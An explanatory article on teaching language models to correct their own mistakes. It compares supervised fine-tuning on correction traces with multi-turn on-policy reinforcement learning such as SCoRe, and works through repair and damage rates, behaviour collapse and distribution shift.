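# Teaching language models to correct their own mistakes: correction traces versus multi-turn on-policy reinforcement learning

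## What self-correction training is and how it is measured

A language model self-corrects when it improves its own earlier answer or action. Self-correction training is any further training meant to make it do so more often. For a model that answers mathematics questions, the benefit is a few more correct answers. The stakes are higher for an agent, which is a model that acts on files, accounts or machines. There the aim is safe recovery, which means that the agent notices its own harmful or mistaken action, then stops, limits or undoes the harm, and reports what happened.

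Developers can teach self-correction in two broad ways. They can train the model to imitate recorded examples of an error and its fix, or they can have it try to correct its own errors and reward it based on the results.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a model trained with its method, SCoRe. The problem was to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. In its first attempt, the model correctly replaced the factors with 4, 6 and 8 and multiplied them to get 192, but it wrote that 192 leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 3. The model then received an automatic message that there might be an error, with an instruction to correct it, "if any". In its second attempt, it reduced the 8 to 1 before multiplying, divided the product, 24, by 7, and correctly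 answered 3.

The model gets that same instruction after every first answer, right or wrong. It received no indication that 1 was wrong, and if it had first answered 3, the same instruction might have led it to change a correct answer.

### Policies, traces and rewards

Training researchers treat a language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible next output a probability. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, as a product over its tokens:

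π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

For a second attempt, the prompt x contains the problem, the first attempt and the instruction to look again. If the model's first attempts change, its second-attempt prompts change too, even on the same problems. This change in prompts causes much of the difficulty of training for self-correction.

A correction trace is a record of a wrong attempt followed by a right one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on such traces adjusts the model to make the recorded text more probable. In the remainder problem, SFT would make the model more likely to write the solution with 24 after writing the one with 192.

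Reinforcement learning does not require recorded corrections. The model produces an attempt, a checker compares its answer with the known one and returns a reward (usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong), and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. Multi-turn reinforcement learning does this over a whole sequence of attempts. Kumar and colleagues use the checker only in training, so at test time the model has to work out for itself whether it made a mistake.

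On-policy data come from the current version of the model being trained. All other data are off-policy, including a person's solutions, another model's outputs and the model's own older outputs. Zhao and colleagues, for example, count replayed traces from earlier policies as off-policy, alongside expert demonstrations and synthetic text from a teacher model. Each update shifts the model's probabilities, so answers collected before training gradually become less like what the current model would write. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when a system generates text and updates the model at the same time, because the model then trains on text from versions of itself that are a few steps out of date. *COPC* (2026) proposes a remedy for such systems.

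Correction traces can become much less useful as the model changes during training. Suppose the traces show mostly arithmetic errors, and training teaches the model to avoid them. Its remaining mistakes are of other kinds, and it has seen no corrections for those. This mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and those the trained model makes is called distribution shift. A separate problem is behavior collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged or nearly so. Kumar and colleagues observed both problems when they fine-tuned on correction traces.

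SFT and reinforcement learning differ in what the training does with an output, while "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe where the output came from. People often confuse these two distinctions because SFT mostly uses off-policy text and reinforcement learning mostly uses on-policy text. But a developer can also sample the model's own current mistakes, attach a good fix to each, and train on the result by imitation. Much of the dispute is about whether this is enough to teach self-correction.

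### Intrinsic correction and outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, use the term intrinsic self-correction for a model's attempt to correct its answer without external feedback. The remainder example is intrinsic. Correction is externally informed when a software test fails, a tool returns an error message, or a person says "this is wrong".

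Models correct mistakes much more easily when they have outside information. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field by source of feedback and concluded that correction works well in tasks with reliable external feedback. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding a mistake separately from fixing it. Models struggled to find logical mistakes, even in clear-cut cases, but their performance rose on all five reasoning tasks once the researchers told them where the mistake was. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models missed errors in their own output that they could correct in text from outside, a "blind spot" that averaged 64.5%.

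Some set-ups are borderline. *Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes RISE, a training method in which the retry message tells the model that its response "is not correct". In most of the tests, the model gets another turn whether it was right or wrong, so the message doesn't indicate whether the answer was right, though it does press the model to change something. In the other test mode, the run ends as soon as the answer is right, so a retry message means that the last answer was wrong, and the correction is externally informed.

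### What prompting alone achieves

By the end of 2023, several groups had reported that a model could improve its reasoning if asked to review its work. Huang and colleagues found that in some of the best-known cases, the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without it, the score slipped to 75.1% after one round of review. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, and to 89.0% after a second round. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

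The standard view became that prompting alone does not produce intrinsic self-correction, at least in reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues largely agreed a year later, except for tasks unusually well suited to checking. They also noted that fine-tuning on large amounts of data could produce the ability.

Results for prompting are now more mixed. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found large gains on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0% without outside help. But when 29 open-weight models revised every answer in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on a reading-comprehension test, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a causal inference test. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models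 the same chance to revise. On multiple-choice mathematics, people gained 5 points on average, while changes for the five main models ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.5. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern. The 2023 title is therefore too sweeping today, but simply asking a model to revise its answer is still an unreliable way to get a better one.

Newer models also make self-correction harder to measure because they correct themselves before they finish a first answer. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive correction, which follows a visible error, from proactive correction, in which a model doubts an earlier step without seeing an error. Proactive correction appeared consistently in reasoning models but was largely absent in ordinary ones. A two-attempt test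 credits these corrections to the first attempt, which leaves less for the second to fix.

### The five measures

Kumar and colleagues score a model with five numbers. The first two are its accuracy on the first attempt and its accuracy on the second. The correction gain, Δ(t1,t2), is the second accuracy minus the first. The repair rate is the share of all problems that go from wrong to right between attempts, and the damage rate is the share of all problems that go from right to wrong. Problems that stay right or stay wrong don't affect the gain, so it equals the repair rate minus the damage rate.

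Before any correction training, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the Google model used for SCoRe's mathematics experiments, scored 52.6% at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. It repaired 4.6% of the problems and damaged 15.8%, which gives a gain of −11.2 points. The test set has 500 problems, so the percentages convert into counts:

| | Right at second attempt | Wrong at second attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
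| Right at first attempt | 184 | 79 | 263 |
| Wrong at first attempt | 23 | 214 | 237 |
| Total | 207 | 293 | 500 |

The 23 repairs are 4.6% of all 500 problems, but 9.7% of the 237 problems the model first got wrong. Likewise, the 79 damaged answers are 15.8% of all problems, but 30.0% of the answers that were right at first. When both rates are taken over all problems, the repair rate minus the damage rate equals the gain. Rates over the wrong or right first answers show how often the model repairs a wrong answer or damages a right one.

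Repairs and damage can be counted as a share of all problems or as a share of the first answers that were wrong or right, and mixing the two counts makes results misleading. Kumar and colleagues write that SCoRe raised the rate of fixing incorrect answers from 9.5% to 14.5% and cut the proportion of correct answers changed from 15.8% to 1.4%. The first pair is a share of wrong first answers (their table implies 9.7% rather than 9.5%), while the second is a share of all problems. As a share of all problems, repairs rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The terms used don't reliably show which count is meant, since *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) uses "repair rate" and "damage rate" for shares of wrong and right first answers. The two counts can differ widely. When Llama-3.1-8B revised its GSM8K answers in Zhang's study, it changed 44 correct answers to wrong ones, which is 3.3% of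 all the problems but 19.1% of those it had first got right.

Write A for first-attempt accuracy, r for the share of wrong first answers that the model repairs, and d for the share of right ones that it damages. Then

Δ(t1,t2) = (1 − A) · r − A · d

For Gemini that is 0.474 × 0.097 − 0.526 × 0.300, or −0.112 again. If r and d stay the same, a model that got 20% right at first would gain 1.8 points, while one that got 90% right would lose about 26, because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to lose.

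*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports real cases of this. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and repaired 23.9% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B kept only 91.7% of its right answers, but it repaired 44.9% of a much larger pool of wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. Raising one rate also tends to lower the other. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B a prompt that pushed it to look for errors, the share of wrong answers repaired rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, averaged over three tests, and the share of right answers kept fell from 90.9% to 67.8%.

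A gain near zero is ambiguous for the same reason. It can mean that the model fixes as many answers as it breaks, or that it has stopped changing its answers. Gemini's gain was −11.2 points, so a program that simply copied Gemini's first answers would have a higher gain, zero.

Even an accurate count of repairs may include some that are not corrections of reasoning. A scoring program marks an answer wrong if it cannot find it in the model's text. If the first attempt runs out of space before giving an answer and the second gives the right one, that counts as a repair. Chen and colleagues split the change in accuracy into a part from answers that were readable both times and a part from changes in readability. They then forced readable answers from reasoning the models had already written. Across 14 pairings of a model with a task, this closed a median 71% of the gap between the raw change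 and the part from readable answers. Most of the models were small, so this share may not carry over to others, but the check takes little compute.

When no checker is available, Qu and colleagues score RISE by a majority vote over all the attempts so far, whereas Kumar and colleagues mostly score SCoRe on the second attempt alone. An improvement "over five turns" in RISE and a correction gain in SCoRe are therefore different quantities and can't be compared directly.

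### Three views of how to train it

Kumar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is essential when a model has only its own outputs to learn from. On this view, the model has to practise correcting its mistakes, with rewards guiding what it learns. RISE instead supports the view that supervised training is enough if the mistakes are the model's own and each is paired with a better answer.

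Both views focus on the learner's own mistakes, while the third holds that traces from other sources can work if they are well made. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) lists two methods of this kind. In SuperCorrect, a teacher model supplies the correction traces, and in S3C-MATH, the developers insert wrong steps into correct solutions and train the model to detect and fix them.

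## How fine-tuning on correction traces failed

Much of the case against correction traces rests on four training runs that Kumar and colleagues carried out before they built SCoRe. They wanted a model to learn self-correction from its own outputs, without help from people or a stronger model. So they had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt mathematics problems, turned its attempts into correction traces, and fine-tuned the same model on them. In the later rounds of one method, the traces came from fine-tuned versions of the model. Because no traces came from a different model, the runs did not test whether a model can learn from corrections that a stronger one wrote.

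The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems with known answers. Kumar and colleagues added 4,500 of its test problems to the 7,500 training problems and tested on the remaining 500.

### Two ways to build the traces

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, began as a way to teach step-by-step reasoning. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write solutions to many problems, fine-tuned on the ones that reached the right answer, and repeated the process with the improved model. Kumar and colleagues followed the protocol from *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023). In each round, the latest model produces new outputs, a checker discards the failures, and fine-tuning starts again from the original base model, which limits how far the model drifts.

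Kumar and colleagues adapted STaR for correction by keeping only traces in which the first answer was wrong and the second was right. They ran three rounds.

This filter leaves out most of what the base model does when it revises. On the test problems, Gemini turned a right answer into a wrong one more than three times as often as the reverse. If it behaved similarly on the training problems, the filter kept its rare successes and discarded the much more common harmful revisions. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the method gets no training signal from discarded outputs, so the model isn't penalized for harmful revisions.

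Pair-SFT takes a wrong answer and a right answer that the base model produced separately for the same problem, and joins them as if the second were a revision of the first, although the model did not see the wrong answer when it wrote the right one. This makes traces easier to get, because any problem that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong can yield one, even if the model never corrected itself on it. Kumar and colleagues ran Pair-SFT for one round.

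They adapted the method from *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022) but left out two parts of it. Welleck and colleagues trained a separate model, the corrector, to fix the output of a frozen generator. During training, they also added the corrector's own new attempts to the pool of examples. With a generator and a corrector of 1.3 billion parameters each, accuracy on GSM8K, rewritten as a programming task, rose from 8.57% to 21.26%. When they tested the effect of adding the corrector's attempts, accuracy was 23.96% with them and 17.60% without, so static pairs still produced much of the improvement.

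The separate corrector may matter more. If the generator never changes, the same model produces the mistakes in the training pairs and the mistakes at test time. In Pair-SFT, one model both answers and corrects, so training it to correct can also change the first answers it has to correct.

Kumar and colleagues trained a second model with each method, adding traces in which both answers were right. They expected these right-to-right traces to teach the model to leave a correct answer alone.

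### The results on MATH

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain (points) | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right traces | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right traces | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

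The last two columns are shares of all 500 problems. Three of the four runs look far better than the base model, almost entirely because they damage fewer answers. Pair-SFT's gain is 13.0 points above the base model's. Fewer damaged answers account for 12.2 of those points and extra repairs for 0.8, or four problems. STaR with right-to-right traces repaired fewer answers than the base model (13 versus 23) but also damaged far fewer (11 versus 79).

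After training, Pair-SFT's second-attempt accuracy is only 1.6 points above the untrained model's first-attempt accuracy. Even the small positive gains between attempts could be noise. Pair-SFT corrected 27 answers and damaged 18, and if these changes are independent, the standard error of its gain is about 1.3 points. For STaR with right-to-right traces, the standard error is about 1.0 point.

STaR trained only on wrong-to-right traces did worst. Kumar and colleagues write that the supervised methods improve self-correction over the base model, but in this run accuracy fell by 14.2 points from the first attempt to the second, compared with 11.2 for the base model. The difference is 15 problems, which could be due to chance. The safer reading is that three rounds of training on successful corrections did not reduce the model's tendency to change right answers to wrong ones.

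Kumar and colleagues attribute these results to behavior collapse and distribution shift. Researchers still use both explanations. For example, *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) applies them to a model that learned through supervised training to repair its own failing programs.

### The evidence for behavior collapse

Kumar and colleagues measured how much the models revised by taking the edit distance between the two answers, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other, and dividing it by their combined length. A ratio of zero means the two answers are identical. The base model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer. The fine-tuned models made only small edits and often none at all, with STaR editing even less than Pair-SFT.

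The STaR model in these plots is the version trained with right-to-right traces, which were included to discourage changes. Its edit ratios also looked much the same on the training traces as on new problems, as expected if it had learned to imitate the traces. If the base model's own revisions were mostly light edits, a model that copies them will edit lightly too. On this reading, the training worked as designed, and the problem was the behavior recorded in the traces.

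### Why likelihood training favors copying

The training objective adds a push of its own. SFT minimizes a loss, the negative log-likelihood of the recorded text. For a second answer y to the prompt x, it is

L = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

Fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, whether it repeats the first answer or corrects it. In the remainder problem from the previous section, the second solution repeats the first almost word for word until it reaches the product 4 · 6 · 8, and the correction takes up only a few symbols.

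Suppose, as an illustration, that a second answer has 200 tokens, and that 190 of them repeat the first answer while 10 differ.

1. Before training, the model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.90 and each changed token a probability of 0.10. The repeated tokens contribute 190 × 0.105 = 20.0 to the loss, and the changed ones 10 × 2.303 = 23.0. The total is 43.0.
2. Training then strengthens a general tendency to copy. Each repeated token now has a probability of 0.99, but each changed token drops to 0.05, because the model expects a copy there as well.
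3. The repeated tokens now contribute 1.9 and the changed ones 30.0. The total has fallen to 31.9.

The loss is about a quarter lower, although the model has become half as likely to write each token of the correction. A model that could locate the error would have an even lower loss, but copying is easier to learn. One rule, "repeat what is above", applies to every trace, whereas finding an error takes different mathematics each time.

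Kumar and colleagues used greedy decoding at test time, which makes the effect stronger. In greedy decoding, the model always writes the most probable next token. If the copied token is even slightly more probable than the correct one at the point of the error, the model copies the error every time. The text then matches the first answer for one more token, which makes the next copy more likely. A moderate preference for copying can therefore produce answers identical to the first ones.

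Right-to-right traces also push the model to repeat itself. When their two answers are alike, they teach little except repetition, and even when the wording differs, they teach the model to keep its final answer. Kumar and colleagues do not give the ratio of right-to-right to wrong-to-right traces, which would help show how strong this effect was.

The copying account fits STaR better than Pair-SFT. In STaR, the model wrote its second answer with the first in its context, so long repeated passages are likely. Pair-SFT joins answers that the model produced separately, and these should overlap less. But a model trained with Pair-SFT may give the same answer twice for another reason. The correct answer in a Pair-SFT trace does not depend on the details of the wrong one, so the model may learn to ignore its first attempt and solve the problem again from the start. With greedy decoding, the new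 solution would often repeat the first. That would explain why Pair-SFT made few correct answers wrong, even though every trace it trained on showed a changed answer. Kumar and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The evidence for distribution shift

To test for distribution shift more directly, they measured how often the Pair-SFT model corrected two kinds of first answer as training went on. The first kind was a fixed set of answers that the base model had written before training. The second kind was answers that the model itself wrote at that point in training.

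The repair rate on the fixed set of answers rose throughout training, strongly for problems in the training set and slightly for new ones, but it fell on the model's own current answers. The model was learning to fix the mistakes in its training data, but this did not carry over to the mistakes it now made.

The same test shows a second gap, between training problems and new ones. The plot's axis for the repair rate runs to 40% for training problems but only to 10% for new problems. The base model wrote the first answers in both cases, so the source of the mistakes doesn't explain the gap. The model may instead have learned the solutions to particular problems more than a skill of correction. This overfitting would weaken Pair-SFT even if the model's mistakes never changed.

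Pair-SFT's final scores do not fully fit the diagnosis either. It solved 52.4% of the 500 test problems on its first attempt, one fewer than the base model, so any shift must have been in the kind of mistakes it made, not their number. It also repaired slightly more of its own answers on the test problems than the base model, 5.4% against 4.6%, even though its repair rate on its own answers to the validation problems fell during training.

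A later experiment that did not use SFT supports the distribution-shift explanation. When Kumar and colleagues ran SCoRe's reinforcement learning without sampling new first answers from the model as it trained, the correction gain was 0.2 points instead of 4.4. First-attempt accuracy hardly changed (60.4% against 60.0%), so stale first answers seem to have hurt correction in particular.

### The code experiment

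Kumar and colleagues also tried Pair-SFT on programming, with a different model, Gemini 1.0 Pro. They trained the model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and tested it on MBPP-R, where it had to repair faulty programs written by another Google model, PaLM 2. They also tested it on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, where it wrote its own programs and then revised them.

| | MBPP-R repaired | HumanEval first attempt | HumanEval second attempt | Gain (points) | Repaired | Damaged |
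|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Pair-SFT | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 | 4.3% | 6.1% |

Fine-tuning on correction traces raised the model's success rate at repairing PaLM 2's programs by 12.5 points, to nearly SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell, whereas revision had raised accuracy before fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that on-policy sampling is important for self-correction.

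The two tests differ in more than who made the mistakes. MBPP-R resembles the training problems, while HumanEval is new to the model, and its prompts, unlike those in MBPP, don't include the tests that the program must pass. Every program in MBPP-R is also wrong, so a model that always rewrites can't break a correct one. That last difference can't fully explain the contrast in results, because the number of programs the model repaired on HumanEval fell from 13 to 7.

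A selection effect also makes PaLM 2's mistakes easier for Gemini to repair than its own. Gemini can solve many of the problems PaLM 2 failed, so it can "repair" those programs by ignoring them and writing new ones. Its own failures are on problems where its usual approach did not work. The base model repaired 47.3% of PaLM 2's faulty programs, but only 13 of its own 76 failures on HumanEval, or 17%. Because this gap existed before training, only the opposite changes in the two rates after training count as evidence against Pair-SFT. Those changes are consistent with distribution shift, but they fit poor transfer from MBPP to HumanEval just as well. Having the model revise PaLM 2's programs on HumanEval problems, or its own on new MBPP problems, would have distinguished the two explanations.

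### How well the diagnoses fit

Kumar and colleagues connect behavior collapse mainly with STaR and distribution shift mainly with Pair-SFT. Their own table does not divide so cleanly.

Pair-SFT trained with added right-to-right traces is the most extreme example of a model not changing its answers. In one run, it corrected none of its 225 wrong answers and made none of its 275 right answers wrong. This means only that no answer changed between right and wrong. The model could have reworded its solutions or replaced one wrong answer with another, and the edit-distance plots don't settle this because they cover Pair-SFT only without those traces. Still, Kumar and colleagues conclude that the added traces biased the model too strongly against changing its answer.

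STaR without right-to-right traces made too many harmful changes, the opposite of collapsing. It changed 98 of its 277 right answers to wrong ones, or 35%, compared with 30% for the base model. Distribution shift doesn't obviously explain this, since STaR collected new traces from the latest model in each round. Kumar and colleagues say that the model in this run had no clear understanding of when to make changes and when not to. Their summary lists only two failures and omits this third one, a failure of judgment.

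The training data probably caused this. Every trace in that run began with a wrong answer, so changing the answer was always correct and the model never had to tell right answers from wrong ones. Adding right-to-right traces, which begin and end with a correct answer, cut the number of right answers the model made wrong from 98 to 11, but the number of wrong answers it fixed also fell, from 27 to 13. The added traces made the model less willing to change its answers, but not much better at knowing which ones to change.

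Other work has also found that training can make a model revise more often without making it revise better. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers pushed a model off topic by interfering with its internal activity, then checked whether it recovered mid-answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures in which 10% to 90% of the examples showed a self-correction, and trained only on the correcting part of each. With a higher share of these examples, the model tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more likely to succeed.

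Supervised traces can therefore produce too much revision or too little, depending largely on the mix of examples. Models also collapsed under plain multi-turn reinforcement learning, where they stopped changing their answers both in Kumar and colleagues' runs and in those of *PAG* (2025). Kumar and colleagues conclude that on-policy data can fix distribution shift but not collapse.

### How far the results reach

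All four runs in the main table used one model, one dataset and one instruction. The programming experiment added a second model from the same family, but included only Pair-SFT. Kumar and colleagues later tested SCoRe on Gemma 2, an open model with 2 billion parameters, but reported no supervised results for comparison. They used the same learning rate and batch size for every method, which keeps the comparison simple. However, settings that suit reinforcement learning may not suit SFT, and they did not look for better ones.

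The base model was also an unusual starting point, since few models lose 11 points when asked to check their work. Stav and colleagues found in 2026 that prompting for self-correction improved the models' pooled results on every benchmark they used, and that on one set of logic puzzles no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from correct to incorrect. Fine-tuning that mainly prevents such changes helps these models less.

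Small models may make few edits to their answers even before fine-tuning. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) looked at cases where the second answer was wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B, before any correction training, had barely edited its first answer in 93% of them, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. A lack of edits after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning caused it.

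Cho and colleagues also trained Qwen with three supervised methods and tested it on MBPP. A simple version gained 0.2 points, a separate corrector like Welleck and colleagues' gained 5.0, and a method called ReVISE gained 6.4. The last two gains are well above any in Kumar and colleagues' table, so gains from supervised correction training are not always near zero. But they were not reliable. With Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the same methods gained less than 2 points on MBPP, and on two unseen sets of programming problems their results ranged from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.5.

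The type of trace may matter too. Kumar and colleagues used traces with two complete answers and an instruction in between. In *Self-Correction Bench*, fine-tuning on reasoning that contained errors and their corrections reduced the "blind spot" for a model's own mistakes by 76%. The improvement carried over to mathematics, although almost none of the training text was mathematical.

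## The case for multi-turn on-policy reinforcement learning

Kumar and colleagues concluded from their failed fine-tuning runs that a model must train on the mistakes it currently makes and be rewarded for correcting them. Reinforcement learning on the model's own sequences of attempts can meet both requirements. It can also penalize harmful revisions, which STaR could not. The strongest version of this view is that no other kind of training produces intrinsic self-correction.

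The first experiment with the approach failed, however.

### Collapse under plain multi-turn reinforcement learning

Before building SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues tried the most direct method, which was to have Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt each problem twice and reward only the second attempt. Since nothing rewarded a better first answer, they expected the second attempt to improve more than the first. Instead, both improved together. The model had quickly learned to keep its first answer.

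One network writes both attempts, so what it learns about a problem from its second attempts also improves its first. Two different policies can then earn the same reward for their second attempts. Suppose there are ten training problems. One policy gets five right on the first attempt and corrects four of the others on the second. Another gets nine right on the first attempt and repeats every answer. Both end with nine right answers. If first attempts also count, the policy that repeats its answers earns 18 points and the one that corrects itself earns 14.

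A large model can learn to repeat its first answer partly by learning the answers to particular training problems. SCoRe's mathematics training used 3,000 updates on batches of 512, drawn from only 12,000 problems. If each item in a batch is one pair of attempts, the model saw each problem more than 100 times on average.

Better first answers generalize to new problems. When Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini on single attempts, its first-attempt accuracy on the test problems rose from 52.6% to 61.8%. Their argument that only the correcting policy generalizes is therefore too strong. The repeating policy also generalizes, but it doesn't include any skill at correction.

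Gemini's starting point also favored repeating its first answers. Revision had lowered its score on the test problems by 11.2 points, and it could avoid that loss just by leaving its answers unchanged. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain a similar collapse the same way in *MM-ReCoder*. Their model wrote programs to redraw charts, and before reinforcement learning its revisions made working programs slightly worse on average, so repeating the first program was the better choice.

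Once a model starts repeating its first answer, it is unlikely to learn to do anything else. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that appears in the model's own samples, and a model that never changes its answer produces no successful corrections to reward.

### How SCoRe works

SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning) trains in two stages. Both use REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, meaning it adjusts the probabilities of sampled outputs according to their rewards. At each training step, the current model writes both attempts afresh. In the formulas below, x₁ and x₂ are the prompts for the first and second attempts, and r₁ and r₂ are the checker's rewards for those attempts, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

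Both stages also subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, π_ref. For a prompt x, it is

KL(x) = Σ π(a | x) · log [π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. The divergence is zero if the two models agree. It grows as the trained model comes to favor answers that the reference model would rarely give.

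Stage I maximizes the average of

r₂ − β₂ · KL(x₁)

As in the plain method, only the second attempt receives a reward, but a KL penalty now holds the first attempt close to what the base model would write. The weight of this penalty, β₂, is 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming. Kumar and colleagues also apply a much weaker KL penalty, with a weight β₁ of 0.01, to both attempts throughout. For example, if a first attempt has 200 tokens and the divergence averages 0.05 per token, the total divergence is 10. The weak penalty would then subtract 0.1 from the reward, while the strong one, at its mathematics weight, would subtract 1.0, which is the full reward for a right answer.

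This penalty stops the model from giving its best answer at once and repeating it. Copying could still lift Gemini's second attempts to the level of the base model's first attempts, but no higher. To earn more reward, the model has to write second attempts that are better than its first. Developers usually use SFT to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but SFT had itself led to collapse here. Stage I is meant to give Stage II a model that still changes its answers. It doesn't produce the best possible model, because it limits how much the first attempts can improve.

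Stage II lets both attempts improve. It maximizes the average of

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) − β₁ · [KL(x₁) + KL(x₂)]

Without the term α(r₂ − r₁), the repeating policy would again score at least as well as the correcting one. This term is a progress bonus, which SCoRe adds to the reward for the second attempt. With α = 10, the rewards are:

| First answer → second answer | Reward for first attempt | Reward for second attempt |
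|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 0 | 11 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | −10 |

The bonus is meant to reward changes from wrong to right answers and penalize the reverse. SCoRe credits each attempt only with its own reward, and r₁ is already fixed when the model writes its second attempt. With the bonus, a right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one, instead of 1, whatever the value of r₁. On average, the bonus therefore makes the second attempt count 11 times as much in training, relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty. This keeps pushing the model to improve its second attempt while the first is also getting better.

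Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the first attempt some credit for the second, by adding 0.8 times the second attempt's reward to the first's, with α set to 1. The first attempt then earned 1.8 if both answers were right, but only 1.6 if the first was wrong and the second right. Answering correctly on the first attempt still earned the most, and the model collapsed much as it had under the plain method.

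SCoRe is not always strictly on-policy. In some experiments, Kumar and colleagues also had the current model correct first attempts sampled from the base model. They found that this could help substantially, especially in Stage II and when training data were limited.

### The main results

| Test and training | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemini 1.5 Flash before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 |
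| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 |

Both gains appear too large to be noise. On MATH, the second attempt solved 22 more of the 500 problems than the first, a gain of 4.4 points with a standard error of about 1.2. On HumanEval, it solved 20 more of 164, a gain of 12.2 points with a standard error of about 3.2. With Self-Refine, which only prompts the model to criticize and revise its work, accuracy fell between attempts by 1.0 point on MATH and 1.2 on HumanEval.

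Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improves self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points, but 11.2 of those points reflect the base model's unusually large loss of accuracy between its first and second attempts. SCoRe's second attempts are 11.8 points more accurate than the base model's first attempts, and 7.4 of those points come from better first attempts.

The programming result is stronger evidence of correction, because first-attempt accuracy did not improve. The model had also trained on a different set of problems (MBPP) from the one used to test it (HumanEval). In one HumanEval problem, it had to count the even and odd digits of a number that might be negative. Its first program tried to read the minus sign as a digit and failed. Its second program removed the sign first and worked.

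A second attempt takes extra computation, which a developer could use to generate more independent solutions instead. Kumar and colleagues compared the two uses with a budget of 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When they used half the budget for independent solutions and the other half to correct each one, the vote raised accuracy by 10.5 points.

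### What each part contributes

Kumar and colleagues then changed one part of SCoRe at a time and tested each version on MATH:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR instead of REINFORCE in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

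Training on single attempts gave the best first answers, but revision made them worse. The accuracy lost through revision still shrank from 11.2 points to 2.4 without any practice at correction, so ordinary reinforcement learning can produce more than half of the 15.6-point improvement. SCoRe's second attempts also beat the single-attempt model's first attempts by only 2.6 points, or 13 problems.

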